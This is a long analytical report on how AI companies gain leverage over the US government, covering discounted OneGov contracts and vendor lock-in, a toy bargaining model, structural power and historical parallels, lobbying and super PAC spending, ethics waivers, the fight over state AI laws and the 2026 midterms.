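The second step, rebuilding the work, is partly technical. Engineers connect a model to an agency's files, security officers approve it for sensitive data, and employees learn which requests get good answers. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force, complained to the Government Accountability Office that the OneGov deals were "100% designed to get people locked in". The cheap offers generally covered chat screens but not application programming interfaces (APIs), which let an agency's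 own software call a model. With an API, an agency can write its software once and change the model later. The office dismissed his protests in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on lock-in.

Agencies were also losing staff as they adopted these tools. In March 2025 GSA closed 18F, an in-house team that built software for other agencies. The administration had other reasons for such cuts, and AI had not replaced the people who left. But the cuts left the government with fewer employees who could build an alternative or judge a supplier's claims.

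OpenAI and Anthropic changed their prices for government agencies in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that agencies will pay half the usual price for each token (the small pieces of text by which labs measure use) until the end of 2028. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 a month per user. For a million government users, that fee would come to $180 million a year, a rough indication of how much OpenAI could later add to the government's bill. Anthropic replaced its $1 offer with a 40 per cent discount. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* described agencies at the time as struggling with "dependency on promotional pricing".

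So far, this shows only that a cheap trial has ended, not that suppliers can dictate terms. Neither new deal requires a minimum purchase, and private customers have also moved to paying by use. Anthropic's discount covers its API, which partly answers Chaillan's complaint. However, The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026) reported that the health department intended to buy Claude without inviting competing offers. An agency that regularly buys this way will stop finding out what other suppliers could offer.

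### A toy example

Suppose an agency values one supplier's service at $100 million and the best rival's at $90 million, over one contract and after paying each company's ordinary price. If the agency can switch freely, the better supplier can charge up to $10 million above its ordinary price. Beyond that, the agency would do better with the rival.

Now suppose the agency has rebuilt its work around the first supplier, and switching would cost 40. The rival's service is worth only 50 to the agency after that cost, so the first supplier can demand a premium of up to 50, even though its product is no better than before. The largest premium is always the gap in quality plus the cost of switching.

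| Situation | Best alternative, after the cost of moving | Largest premium |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is free | 90 | 10 |
| Switching costs 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Portable software cuts the switching cost to 15 | 75 | 25 |
| The rival improves from 90 to 98, but switching still costs 40 | 58 | 42 |
| The rival closes, and the agency's own system is worth 60 but costs 40 to restore | 20 | 80 |

In this example, making it easier to switch saves the agency about three times as much as having a rival supplier that is nearly as good. The leading AI labs' models are often close in quality, so most of a lab's power over an agency would come from the cost of switching.

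The supplier can take its premium in money or in policy. It might charge 20 and ask for concessions that the agency values at another 30, such as a longer contract, weaker audits or a softer rule. Policy concessions can be easier to obtain than money. Suppose the agency values an audit at 5 and dropping it saves the firm 25, while most of the harm falls on citizens. Both negotiators would then prefer to drop the audit in exchange for a lower price.

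The example also explains the one-dollar offers. Each supplier that expects to gain 40 from a locked-in customer can afford to give up nearly that much to win the first contract. Economists call this pattern "bargains then rip-offs". The government might pay roughly a fair price over both periods, but the officials who announce the early savings often aren't the ones who have to pay the higher prices later.

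A supplier may be unable to charge the largest possible premium. The firm may have more to lose than the customer if they stop doing business, or the customer may accept a loss to punish the firm. The Pentagon did this when it excluded Anthropic while still using Claude for classified work.

### Structural power and lobbying

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described a broader kind of dependence in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private owners decide how much to invest and whom to hire. Officials can forbid a business to do something, but they generally cannot order it to build a factory, so they have to offer incentives. Voters blame governments for unemployment, so officials look after businesses' needs even when nobody asks them to. Lindblom called this the "privileged position of business".

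This is structural power, and it differs from lobbying in how it works and what evidence it leaves. A firm lobbies by taking steps such as hiring a former official or arranging a meeting, whereas structural power needs no contact. A minister who expects a data-centre company to cancel a project may abandon the idea of a tax before anyone has proposed it, and a ban on lobbying would not change that minister's reasoning. The two often work together, since a lobbyist who warns of lost jobs reminds officials of something they already fear.

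Lindblom's account has trouble explaining why business so often loses. In the decade before his book appeared, Congress had passed major environmental and consumer laws that many companies opposed. Later work treats structural power as varying between firms. In a 2014 article, Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the bank rescues of 2008. HSBC, a healthy bank that earned most of its profits abroad, could stay out of Britain's rescue scheme. Healthy American banks such as JPMorgan Chase accepted public money under pressure because they depended on the US market and their regulators' goodwill. American AI labs look more like JPMorgan because, although they have customers around the world, their head offices, most of their data centres and their supply of chips are within the US government's reach.

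Smaller countries are in a weaker position. When Australia planned in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the sides reached an agreement (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*). Parliament still passed the law, with amendments that Facebook had sought. Microsoft had weakened Google's threat by publicly offering Bing as a replacement.

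Singapore, by contrast, is an example of potential rather than documented influence. Singh and Reuel note that the technology industry produced 17.7 per cent of the country's economic output in 2024, and suggest that firms could deter strict rules by threatening to leave. They do not describe a rule that Singapore gave up for this reason.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company shows how far a state can delegate its powers and how slowly it may take them back. Elizabeth I chartered the company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Later charters let it raise troops, make war and run courts. In 1765 the Mughal emperor also granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal.

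The British government came to depend on the East India Company's money. From 1767 the company owed it £400,000 a year in return for keeping control of its Indian territory. When the company ran short of cash and had to ask for a loan, Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and set up a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal. A 1784 act put a government board in charge of the company's political decisions. Parliament ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it from trading altogether in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territories and army.

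Parliament had to renew the company's charter about every 20 years, so it could have acted much earlier. Instead, it took 85 years to move from the first serious controls to full Crown rule, and it acted mainly when the company needed money or had visibly failed. During this period, some of the company's shareholders sat in Parliament.

The comparison has limits, because a software supplier has no army and collects no taxes. But it does show that keeping final legal authority may give a government little protection if using it would mean losing money that ministers have already planned to spend.

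### Bremmer's technopolar world

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks that some technology firms have become geopolitical powers. In 2021 he described a "technopolar" world, in which firms as well as states shape economies, security and politics. Firms run the cloud systems, satellites and cybersecurity services that governments need, and only a few can build advanced AI. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer argues that a hybrid order had emerged by 2025, in which Chinese firms serve the Communist Party while corporate and state power are merging in the United States.

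A firm can have considerable influence over a government even though the state still has the courts, the police, the armed forces and the land on which data centres stand. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline within hours by sending a letter. The political scientist Susana Coroado, whose work Singh and Reuel discuss, does not expect technology firms to replace states, but she thinks that rich firms may be able to capture political power, subdue it or sometimes ignore it.

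Bremmer's best example is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. It kept Ukraine connected after Russia invaded in 2022. Some months later, Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea so that its sea drones could attack Russian ships, and Musk refused. This is a clearly documented case of a private owner deciding where an army at war could use its communications.

It is less clear that Musk had this power over the United States. Bremmer writes that even the Pentagon could not change his mind, but Musk said in 2023 that he would have switched the service on if the president had ordered it, and that no order came. If so, Washington had authority it did not use. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine, which put part of the service under contract instead of leaving it to a donor's discretion. Ukraine, by contrast, had no comparable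 network and no practical way to compel an American company.

In June 2025, Musk and President Trump quarrelled in public, and Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that he would retire Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that carries NASA's astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. This is very close to Lindblom's idea, because the government's dependence on the company protected it when its owner had lost political favour.

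Bremmer's newer account fits these events better than his original one. He describes Microsoft and Palantir as thriving on their ties to the US government. Those ties give them influence, but also make them poor examples of powers independent of the state.

### Cloud contracts, Palantir and executives in uniform

The government's largest technology agreements give firms very different kinds of influence.

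| Agreement | Stated value | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon cloud contract, December 2022 | Up to $9 billion | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for orders |
| Amazon's OneGov cloud deal, 2025 | Up to $1 billion in credits | Agencies get cloud services and help with modernising their systems |
| Palantir's US Army agreement, 2025 | Up to $10 billion over ten years | Merges 75 contracts; the Army need not spend the full sum |

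The two military figures are ceilings, the most that the government may order. They are not promises of income.

The Pentagon's cloud contract with four suppliers followed a failed attempt to use one. In 2019 the department chose Microsoft alone for a contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the project in 2021. Having four suppliers makes it easier for the department to refuse one company's terms for new work. It helps less with a system that already runs on one company's cloud, because the department would have to rebuild parts of the system to move it.

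Amazon's credits make it cheaper for agencies to move to its cloud. The first agency to use them was the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, whose services 160 million Americans rely on, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. The agency also uses Oracle's cloud under another OneGov deal, so it has kept an alternative. No public evidence suggests that Amazon has used the credits to win a concession.

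Palantir makes software that combines an organisation's data so that staff can search it and act on it. Its agreement with the Army brought 15 direct contracts and 60 related ones under a single deal, with discounts for buying more. The documented effect is that the Army relies more openly on one company, at lower prices. The Army could be harmed later if the discounts ended after officers had organised years of work in Palantir's software. Leaving might also lead to a dispute like the one in New York, where the city's police replaced Palantir with their own system in 2017. According to BuzzFeed News, the two sides disagreed about whether the company had to hand over past analysis in a form that the new software could read.

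In June 2025 the Army also commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They advise the Army part-time on new technology in a unit called Detachment 201. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million three days after the ceremony, and Palantir's agreement followed within two months.

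The timing proves little, because contracts this large take months to arrange. The Army said the four would stay out of matters that could benefit their employers, and there is no public evidence that any of them steered a contract. But the firms have gained access, because their executives can learn how the Army thinks about its future needs and influence which solutions officers see as normal. A rule that makes an adviser withdraw from a particular purchase does not cover that kind of influence.

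### Private funding for the Genesis Mission

Technology companies help to pay for the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. In October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in tools and computing. Nvidia offered $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*.

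The 11 firms pledged $2.4 billion in compute credits, not cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* points out that the White House did not say how it had calculated the value, how long the credits would last or how agencies would share them. If the companies counted their pledges at list prices, the credits would cost them less than the stated value. Amazon's part of the pledge, up to $50 million over three years, is in credits on existing contracts, so it also encourages scientists to keep using Amazon's cloud.

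The companies' gifts matter more because Congress has been reluctant to fund the Genesis Mission. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for the mission, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The companies' pledges are about five times the Senate figure, although the two sums cover different things and perhaps different periods. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said that limited funding was "why partnerships are important".

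Agencies have committed more than $5 billion of their own, so the mission would not simply stop if the companies left. The donors' documented influence is over the tools, and there is no public evidence that they chose the scientific problems. Researchers will write programs for Nvidia's chips and prepare data for particular models, and after a few years they may find it hard to use anything else. Congress could end up paying for products it never decided to buy, because laboratories had built their work around them while they were free.

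### What a "national champion" would receive

On 15 November 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions", private firms that a government promotes as serving the national interest. The list was to include Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*.

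The next day the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies for its American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI). Nineteen companies lead the groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The program may be the plan the Journal had heard about, since the reported benefits are the same. But three days later Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, treated the champions list as still to come.

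Champions could get faster decisions on export licences, government support for their business abroad and access to federal financing, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. American officials will offer the 33 groups' packages to foreign buyers from what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls a "menu". The selected companies will still have to persuade customers to sign a contract.

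In return, the government required each group to offer everything from chips to finished applications and to name a country or region where it wanted to sell. The commerce secretary then judged whether the package served the national interest. A package generally meets the test for American content if at least 51 per cent of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*.

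Quicker licensing helps companies that need many licences the most, and the government was extending the licence requirement that same week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers that meet reporting rules. The Commerce Department can therefore help a favoured company past a barrier it controls, which at first strengthens the state's bargaining position.

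The balance might change if the exports succeed. If American diplomats persuaded a dozen foreign ministries to rely on a lab's model, officials who later wanted to suspend it, as they suspended Fable 5, would also be letting down governments that had trusted their recommendation. That would give the lab protection it had not asked for. No such case has yet come to light. Anthropic is reportedly on the list while the Pentagon still treats it as a supply-chain risk, which suggests that official praise gives a company little protection from other parts of the government.

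### Remedies and their costs

A government can reduce a supplier's power by making it cheaper to leave or by improving the alternatives. Either way, it has to spend money before it knows whether it will need to switch.

The simplest remedy is to use several suppliers. In the toy example, keeping a second supplier ready might cut the switching cost from 40 to 15, which would lower the largest possible premium by 25. The agency would therefore gain up to 25, but it would have to connect and security-test two systems and might get smaller discounts on smaller orders. The suppliers also need to be independent of each other, because two labs whose models run in the same company's data centres could fail together, and cloud providers can already influence whether a model stays on sale.

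GSA acts as the government's "one buyer" to try to increase its bargaining power. It estimates that agencies can save 70 to 90 per cent on tools they already use. Before OneGov, agencies often paid different prices for identical products. A single buyer can credibly threaten to move millions of users to another supplier only if those users are able to switch. Bulk discounts may also draw most agencies to the same supplier.

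*Portable systems* make an agency's threat to switch suppliers more believable. Contracts can require API access, data in open formats and help with moving to a successor, but the agency then has to do without features that only one supplier offers. Unlike ordinary software, two AI models can give different answers to the same request through the same interface, so an agency that switches has to test its work again. A benefits office, for example, would need to check whether the new model makes more mistakes when it summarises disabled people's claims.

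In-house staff can run those tests and spot an inflated price. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues that "more affordable mission-driven staff" could build public AI systems and judge private ones. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood calls the idea absurd, because leading labs pay far more than the government and would hire away anyone it trained.

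Lockwood's objection holds for researchers who can train a frontier model, but it is weaker for engineers who can connect, test and replace models that others have trained. Hiring 200 of these engineers at an illustrative $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about 11 per cent of what the Department of Veterans Affairs pays Microsoft. Federal pay scales would not normally allow such salaries, so Congress would have to make an exception, which other civil servants might resent.

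*Public computing* is the most expensive remedy. Lockwood doubts that the government could compete with the largest AI companies at the frontier, and spending figures support that view. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a national AI resource for researchers would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic's commitments for a single year are about $70 billion, roughly 27 times as much. The Energy Department relies on contractors for its supercomputers, so a public data centre would still depend on private chipmakers.

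A public system can improve an agency's bargaining position even if it is weaker than the best private models. The agency could run an open-weight model on government machines. If that system were worth 70 in the toy example, and cost only 5 to switch to because staff kept it ready, the main supplier could demand a premium of at most 35 instead of 50. The public system would save money only if it cost less than 15, but it would also protect the agency if the supplier failed or withdrew. To keep it ready, the agency would have to do some of its everyday work on the weaker model, and employees who had used a better one would probably complain.

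## How technology firms seek influence through money, appointments and lobbying

Officials may protect a company they depend on without being asked, which is how structural power works. Technology companies also seek influence directly by paying for election advertising, hiring lobbyists, sending executives into government, proposing wording for new rules and calling the president. In 2025 and 2026 several of them spent more on these efforts than ever before, yet Congress still refused to pass the law that many of them wanted most, a ban on states regulating AI.

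### Stigler and Culpepper on business power

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because governments can subsidise them, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products and fix prices. In his account, politicians provide these favours in return for votes and money.

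An industry can win favourable rules because a few companies share the gains while the costs are spread across many people. Suppose a rule costs each of 340 million Americans $1 a year and brings one company $340 million. The company can afford to spend millions to get the rule, but few citizens would give up an afternoon to save $1. The economist George Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads. Limits were tighter where railways carried freight over short distances and so had more business to lose to trucks.

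A safety test that costs $10 million would be a minor expense for a leading AI lab but could ruin a start-up. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of supporting regulation to gain such an advantage, which the company denied. But critics also accuse labs of regulatory capture when they oppose regulation. Since either position can be explained as capture, a company's stance is weak evidence of it without evidence of who would gain from the rule.

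Fear of regulatory capture has influenced some proposals for regulating AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a single central regulator, partly on grounds of political economy. Under his plan, the government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify labs. Certified labs would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A lab would gain less by capturing one of several certifiers than by capturing a single regulator, but it could choose the most lenient certifier, so the plan includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract labs.

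For *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because few voters cared and politicians and journalists relied on the managers' expertise. He argues that once voters pay attention to an issue, politicians can gain support by opposing business, and expertise matters less. AI is a good test of this argument because public attention to it rose sharply between 2025 and 2026.

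### Campaign money

A super PAC is a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Four super PACs have focused on AI.

| Group | What it wants | Known funders |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One national framework with light regulation, in place of state laws | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the investors Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Joe Lonsdale |
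| Public First | Stricter oversight | Anthropic; employees of several other labs |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Less state regulation | Meta |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stricter rules, and a counterweight to Leading the Future | Current and former OpenAI employees; John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm |

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. It runs one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans, plus a nonprofit that can buy issue advertisements without naming its donors. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). Public First Action, an opposing group, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps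 News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026). It does not disclose its donors either, though Anthropic announced its gift.

The two largest networks agree on more than their advertising suggests. Both accept some safeguards, including protection for children, according to an article republished by Representative Lieu's office. They differ most over whether federal law should override, or preempt, state AI laws.

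Political donations can make it easier to meet senior policymakers. In a 2016 experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the offices learned that the people attending were donors, senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

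A large campaign fund can also frighten politicians who have received nothing from it, and if the threat works, the group behind it may never have to spend the money. Leading the Future still held $31 million in July 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and members of Congress had to consider that it might be spent against them.

### Lobbying

American companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, compiled most of the filings below in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The 2025 figure for Anthropic comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026).

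| Company | All of 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |

In the next quarter Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each. These sums add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the total at $7.5 million in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code while the two labs use the lobbying law's.

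The growth in lobbying spending has come from specialist AI firms. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta remained the biggest spender among the large technology firms, with $5.9 million in the third quarter. But Meta spent about $19 million in the first nine months, slightly behind its 2025 pace.

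Lobbyists give a company early warning of legislation and regular contact with officials. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, and a company needs people to read them and explain to congressional staff how each would affect it. In the third quarter, OpenAI's lobbyists discussed copyright, security tests for frontier models and protection from antitrust law for labs that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

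Clients also pay lobbyists partly for their personal connections. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office, even though their expertise had not changed. But access often achieves little. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Most of the policies did not change, which suits a company that wants no new rules.

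### David Sacks and the conflict-of-interest rules

An industry has less need to lobby an official who already shares its views. Trump appointed David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks served as a "special government employee", which let him remain a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. Special government employees are outside experts who work for the government no more than 130 days in any 12 months, and they face looser ethics rules than ordinary officials. Senator Warren's office (2025) pointed out, in a letter questioning how many days Sacks had worked, that a private employer may also pay them for time they spend on government work.

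A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, forbids officials from taking part in government matters that affect their own financial interests. The person who appoints an official can waive the ban if they find the interest too small to be likely to affect the official's work. The White House gave Sacks waivers for both cryptocurrency and AI. The cryptocurrency waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. These are rules for a whole industry rather than decisions about one named company, but one such rule can still raise the value of hundreds of investments at once.

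Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, including at least $85 million of Sacks's own, according to Weiss (2025). He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis. A White House spokeswoman replied that Sacks had addressed potential conflicts and that his insights were invaluable.

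Outsiders cannot settle the argument because Sacks's public filings omit the value of his remaining stakes and when he sold others, according to *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation. Even full disclosure would not reveal his motives. He favoured light regulation before he took the job, and Trump may have chosen him for that reason. Conflict-of-interest rules exist because nobody can reliably tell whether an official is acting on principle or for profit when both lead to the same decision.

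Sacks reached his limit of working days and left the post in March 2026, according to Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. He then became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. The statute's test is even looser for outside experts on advisory committees. The government only has to certify that its need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict of interest.

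His colleague Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, helped shape Trump's AI action plan. In June, Krishnan announced that he was leaving to start an outside institution on AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). Former officials like him can take their knowledge and contacts with them.

### Drafting rules and calling the president

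Few voters read the definitions and exemptions in a bill, so companies have much to gain by proposing them. Issue One reports that Meta tried to add wording to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given its industry complete immunity from claims about child safety and privacy, ending thousands of lawsuits. An attempt is weaker evidence of influence than a clause that Congress adopted. AI companies had more success with the June 2026 testing order, and they will draft the first standards under the White House Accord.

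Direct access lets an executive bypass the staff who would normally examine a request. Trump cited a call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as one reason he did not send the National Guard to San Francisco in October 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Issue One also says that the White House intervened to spare Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing in July 2026. Offering the government shares, as OpenAI has done, may also win a president's favour.

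Executives can use such access without holding office. Sacks had left his White House post by May, when his call led Trump to cancel the signing of the first testing order.

### The fight over state AI laws

Many AI companies dislike having to follow different rules in each state. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In an example of what Culpepper calls quiet politics, the provision took up about two pages of a bill of more than 1,000. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the provision was there and would have voted no if she had.

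The provision soon drew objections from Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against it. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the provision's main Senate supporter, but abandoned it within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to one to remove the provision.

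Late in the year, supporters tried again to add similar wording to the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Issue One calls the order a moratorium on AI regulation, but that overstates it, because a president cannot repeal a state law by order. A state can keep enforcing its law unless a court or Congress stops it.

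In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state laws. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, later proposed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would override some state laws and set national safety rules.

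By early December 2026 Congress had passed no such law. The Democrats' victory in November makes broad preemption far less likely, because their proposals generally let states go further than the federal rules, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Laws in states such as California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will therefore probably continue to set companies' minimum standards. Republicans control Congress until January and could still add preemption to an urgent bill, but they would probably need Democratic votes in the Senate.

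The industry's success depended on who was deciding. A sympathetic president gave it as much as an executive order could. The House approved a provision the industry wanted when few members had noticed it, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously once the subject was in the news.

### What the 2026 midterms showed

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives the spending and results for the two main networks.

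| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |
| Average spending per candidate | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |

Leading the Future had a higher win rate than Public First, at 85 per cent against 59, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. It spent more than $4 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, and she lost. Two of its other Republican candidates lost House races in North Carolina and Montana, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado.

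In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) concluded that the industry's groups had failed while the pro-safety groups had "won big". The pro-safety groups' record of ten wins from 17 was more modest than that suggests, though they did succeed in electing experienced lawmakers who favour regulation. Hashim also thought that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won almost everywhere, including in states where AI played little part, so Graham might have lost even without a dispute about AI.

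Exit polls may overstate how much AI mattered to voters, because people who are asked about one issue often call it important even if they would not have mentioned it themselves. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* (Walters, 2026). Local votes are clearer evidence, because voters had to decide on a specific proposal, and 43 cities chose to restrict data centres.

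The June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan is the clearest example of a group defeating a candidate but not his policy. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, while pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same AI regulation agenda (Fortune, 2026). The attack may also have helped Bores before he lost. He was polling in single digits before Leading the Future became involved, according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

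A campaign group may gain little control even when its candidate wins. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor. Public First also advertised for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Donalds won after coming out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders opposed.

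The AI networks account for only part of technology executives' political giving. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in the election cycle, mostly to help Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks together. He spent about half of it supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

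### What would prove influence

Nvidia's exports to China show how hard it is to prove that lobbying caused a decision. The US government had blocked the company from selling its most advanced chips there, which cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales. In 2025 Nvidia increased its lobbying budget from $640,000 to about $4.9 million, and Huang met Trump several times. Trump relaxed the ban in July and allowed more powerful chips in December, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

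Trump had other reasons to change the policy. His administration was negotiating with China over rare-earth minerals, and the government arranged to take a share of the sales. Sacks argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and help it grow. Any of these reasons might have led to the same decision without any lobbying.

A company's lobbying budget shows how much it wants something, but is weak evidence of whether lobbying obtained it. Nvidia spent about $5 million on lobbying. Suppose it could gain $50 billion in sales, half of which would be profit. Lobbying would then cover its cost, on average, if it raised the chance of those sales by only 0.02 percentage points. A company with this much at stake can sensibly pay for lobbying that almost never works.

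Companies also lobby against each other, so they cannot all succeed. Anthropic, for example, lobbied for strict chip controls and lost. A fair test of whether lobbying works has to include losers like Anthropic as well as winners like Nvidia, because looking at either company alone would be misleading. By election day, Public First had outspent Leading the Future, so it was plainly untrue of the AI campaign groups that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", as POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action as saying.

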